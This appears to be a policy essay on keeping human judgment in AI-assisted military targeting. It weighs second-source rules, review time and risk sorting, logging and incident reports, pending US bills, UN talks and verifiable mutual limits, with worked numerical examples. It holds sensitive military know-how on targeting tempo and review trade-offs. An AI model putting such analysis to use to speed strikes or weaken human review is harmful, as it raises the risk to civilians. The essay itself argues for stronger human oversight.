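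Handing control to a person in cases of doubt works only if the doubt is noticed. If the software measures its own uncertainty, it will stay in charge when it is confident but wrong. Each change of control can also cause confusion about who is deciding, especially if it happens several times in an hour.

Annett and Giordano accept that responsibility must extend to the way people configure the system. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers' decisions affect outcomes more as systems become more autonomous. A commander can fairly be held responsible for the settings only if he understands their effects. He could review what the system would do in twenty sample situations and change the settings until he was willing to accept responsibility for all twenty responses. This would take time, but he could do it before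 the mission.

### A second source for each target

Another proposal keeps human approval at the same stage but requires a second source of information before anyone approves a target. This mainly protects restraint. It works only if the second source can reveal errors in the first, which is hard to arrange.

Suppose an analyst identifies a building as a barracks from an old satellite picture. The label goes into a database, a planning program copies it, and an AI model repeats it in a summary. An officer now has four documents that agree, but they all rest on the same picture. A useful rule would require a second source with a different origin and a recent date, such as a drone video from the past week.

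If a force must have a second source before it strikes, the number of sound targets it holds back depends on how often it can get one in time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, a second source is available for 90% of wrong and sound targets alike, and it exposes 80% of the wrong targets it covers. It covers 45 wrong targets and exposes 36. The force also holds back the 5 wrong targets that have no second source, so it avoids 41 mistakes. But it also holds back the 95 of 950 sound targets that lack one.

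The force loses little by waiting to send a drone tomorrow if those 95 targets are mostly depots and bridges, but if they are launchers that will be gone in ten minutes, it loses them all, and some will shell the town again. A commander will reasonably want an exception for targets that are about to disappear. Because staff can call almost anything urgent, an officer who uses the exception should have to record why the target could not wait.

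### Spending saved time on checking

A force could also use some of the time AI saves for better checks. In the earlier example, faster search cut a strike from 60 minutes to 22. If the force then doubles its 15-minute review of each target, the strike takes 37 minutes, still much less than the original 60.

When a force has too many targets for that, it can give the riskiest ones a longer review. In a hypothetical example with the same 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, a 15-minute review catches 80% of mistakes and a 1-minute review catches 30%.

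| Plan | Total review time | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes for every target | 15,000 minutes | 10 |
| 1 minute for every target | 1,000 minutes | 35 |
| 15 minutes for the riskiest 200, which hold 40 of the mistakes, and 1 minute for the rest | 3,800 minutes | 15 |
| The same, but with sorting no better than chance | 3,800 minutes | 30 |

In the third plan, the long reviews take 3,000 minutes and the short ones 800. Reviewers miss 8 of the 40 mistakes among the riskiest targets and 7 of the 10 among the rest. The plan takes about a quarter as long as a full review but lets five more wrong targets through. If the sorting is no better than chance, the 200 targets rated riskiest contain only 10 of the 50 mistakes. Reviewers then miss 2 of those and 28 of the other 40.

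More generally, if the riskiest group contains h of the 50 mistakes, reviewers approve 35 − 0.5h wrong targets, which is one fewer for every two additional mistakes sorted into that group. The force could instead divide the 3,800 minutes evenly, giving each target 3.8 minutes. If these reviews caught 55% of mistakes, reviewers would approve 22 or 23 wrong targets. Sorting would then be worthwhile only if it put more than half of the mistakes in the riskiest group.

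Staff could sort targets by the age of the data, the distance to the nearest homes, and whether sources disagree. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require staff to send uncertain or anomalous AI outputs for additional human review. This might not catch a mistake like the one in Minab, because software can assign high confidence to a result based on outdated data. Sorting targets by the date their data was last checked would probably catch that kind of mistake.

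A force can test its sorting by fully reviewing a random sample of the targets it has sorted as simple. Reviewing 50 of the 800 each day would take 700 extra minutes a day. One day's sample would show very little, but after ten days with the same daily numbers, reviewers should have found about 5 mistakes if the sorting is good and about 20 if it is no better than chance.

A commander does not have to accept 15 wrong targets instead of 10. Twenty reviewers working at the same time could give all 1,000 targets a full review in twelve and a half hours. A force usually has time for this when the targets are fixed and it chooses the day of the attack, as in the opening strikes on Iran.

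However, commanders tend to use the saved time to attack more targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the more than 1,000 targets selected on the first day in Iran were ten times as many as staff could have processed before Maven. It also describes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Doctrine could limit this by capping target nominations according to the number of reviewers. If each target needs 15 minutes of review, one reviewer can handle 32 in an eight-hour shift, and a commander who wants more targets would need more reviewers. Commanders would dislike such a rule because it would restrict them most when they are eager to attack.

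### Logs and incident reports

Automatic logs protect accountability only if someone outside the unit can use them. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, calls for records of decisions by operators, commanders and legal advisers throughout a system's life. The records should serve both internal needs and independent review, perhaps by an inspector with a security clearance who does not report to the commander.

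Incident reports can also help prevent later mistakes. If reviewers catch 40 of the 50 wrong targets in a day, the force has 40 near misses to learn from. If 15 of them came from database entries more than five years old, the commander has reason to hold every entry that old until someone checks it. A force that investigates only after a bad strike would find this pattern much later.

Civil aviation encourages honesty by protecting people who report their mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties when somebody promptly reports an unintentional violation. But a family whose home was hit may want the person who made the mistake to face consequences, which would be impossible if the army promised everyone immunity. A sensible compromise would protect people who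 report near misses and honest errors but not those who acted recklessly or hid what they did.

The definition of an incident also matters. Just Security found that most of the Senate bills focus on technical failures, and that few require reports on civilian harm or on officers trusting a system too much. If a program correctly displays an outdated label and an officer approves the strike, a database limited to malfunctions might omit the strike because the program did not malfunction.

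### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee included several of these ideas in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who want the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight.

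Arms Control Today explains that the systems covered would have to let people supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something failed. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository.

Section 1647 of the draft covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. That would close much of the gap in Directive 3000.09, which leaves out programs that only recommend targets. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers by risk and set a level of human judgment for each. Staff would also have to learn how to question, override and disengage the software.

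The committee would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would also forbid both lethal force without appropriate human judgment and the use of AI to monitor or profile people in the United States. The ban on launch decisions is clear, but it would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Gillibrand wanted to prohibit. The ban on lethal force depends on what "appropriate" means, and it has no waiver, unlike a similar ban that Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed.

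The draft defines "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). It requires that commanders and operators be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the setting in which the weapon operates. This is better than leaving judgment undefined, but Just Security notes that none of the bills specifies how much time a reviewer needs or deals with the pace of AI-assisted campaigns. An officer who has 20 seconds to review an attack and is able to stop it might still satisfy much of the definition.

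Congress would also need someone to enforce these rules. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. One critic told Small Wars Journal that without accountability mechanisms the provision might preserve only "the appearance of human control". Section 1653 partly addresses this by requiring the defense secretary to issue rules that keep a clear, accountable chain of command. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) is more specific and would designate an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. But a "class" could be very large, so one officer might have to answer for thousands of strikes he never looked at.

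The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would write most of the requirements itself. The proposal would require an update to Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, a description that fits Maven quite well.

In July, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, said no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a human being. The bill would require the Pentagon to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target with a second source.

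Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as a "non-AI source", but the bill would require only a source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", so an AI summary that an analyst had edited might qualify. The bill also sets no limit on the source's age. The old database entry for the school in Minab came from people, so officers who checked Maven's recommendation against it might have complied with the bill and still attacked the school.

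The bill is also looser than Beyer's promise. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for a decision to use a system with lethal intent, so a commander who decides to launch a hunting drone has arguably met the requirement before the drone finds anyone. But the duty to verify "any target" could be much stricter, since nobody can check a lorry that a drone finds after losing its radio link. Read literally, the duty would stop such missions for five years. The Pentagon would probably argue that the commander can verify a type of target in advance, and the bill does not settle the point.

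The bill exempts missile defences, which is sensible when a crew has only seconds to act. It would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress within a year how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. Congress would then have figures on how much restraint slows the use of force, but it should also ask how many mistaken strikes the procedures had prevented, because otherwise the report would make every check look purely harmful.

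The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of these proposals to become law. The House text of the final bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. Its procurement and research sections include standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels. Those sections do not show whether negotiators kept the Senate committee's rules on human judgment, target records and nuclear launch, which were in a later part of the Senate's draft. Both chambers normally vote on the final bill in December or January, and the president then has to sign it.

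### The UN decision to draft rules

An American law would not bind anyone else's forces. The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

At a conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026, member governments agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

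Most of the states taking part wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states backed such an instrument halfway through the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Bot Mutiny's article stresses Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames opposition from both Russia and the United States.

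The mandate is for governments "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Agreeing to draft a text is progress, but Russia or the United States can still block the result.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and members of both treaties have destroyed large stockpiles. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable and harder to sell, but it would do little to reassure an American commander worried about how quickly China's forces can fire.

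### Mutual limits and how to verify them

That worry is the basis of the argument that, because tempo is relative, only mutual limits can relieve the pressure for speed.

To illustrate the argument with invented scores, suppose a force gains 3 points if it is faster than its enemy and loses 3 if it is slower. If it cuts its review, it also loses 1 point because it makes more mistakes. Its total score depends on what both sides do.

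| | Enemy keeps its review | Enemy cuts its review |
|---|---|---|
| Force keeps its review | 0 | −3 |
| Force cuts its review | 2 | −1 |

Whatever the enemy does, the force scores higher if it cuts its review. The enemy can reason in the same way, so both cut and end up with −1, although both would have scored 0 if they had kept their reviews. An agreement that each side trusted would let them do that. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

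However, the result depends on how much the mistakes matter. If they subtract 4 points instead of 1, a force scores −1 if only it cuts its review and −4 if both sides do. It then does better to keep its review whatever the enemy does, and needs no treaty to do so. A government that depends on local people for intelligence, or on allies for bases, may well be in this position.

Much of the pressure to act quickly is also unrelated to the enemy's speed. Even a perfect treaty on reaction times would not have made American commanders check the school in Minab before they attacked it. Mutual limits matter most for drones and missiles that face each other at close range, where a few seconds can decide who survives.

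Any such limit would be hard to verify, because two drones that look identical may carry different software, and an engineer can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one with an overnight update. Governments will also be reluctant to show inspectors their targeting code, because an enemy who studied it could learn to fool it.

Cryptography could make it harder to invent evidence of human approval months after an attack. After each attack, a force could file a digital fingerprint of its log with an international body. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but an altered log would no longer match it. If another state complained about an attack, the force could hand over the log, and investigators could confirm that it was the original. This would not prevent a force from recording a false approval at the time or leaving an attack out altogether.

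Limits on visible behaviour are easier to check. Two navies could agree to keep their armed drones 20 kilometres apart, and each could watch the other's by radar without inspecting any code. The distance would also give some warning if a drone broke the limit. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, which is enough time for an officer to look at the screen and call the other navy. A missile at 300 metres per second covers the same distance in 67 seconds, so missile-carrying drones would have to stay much farther apart.
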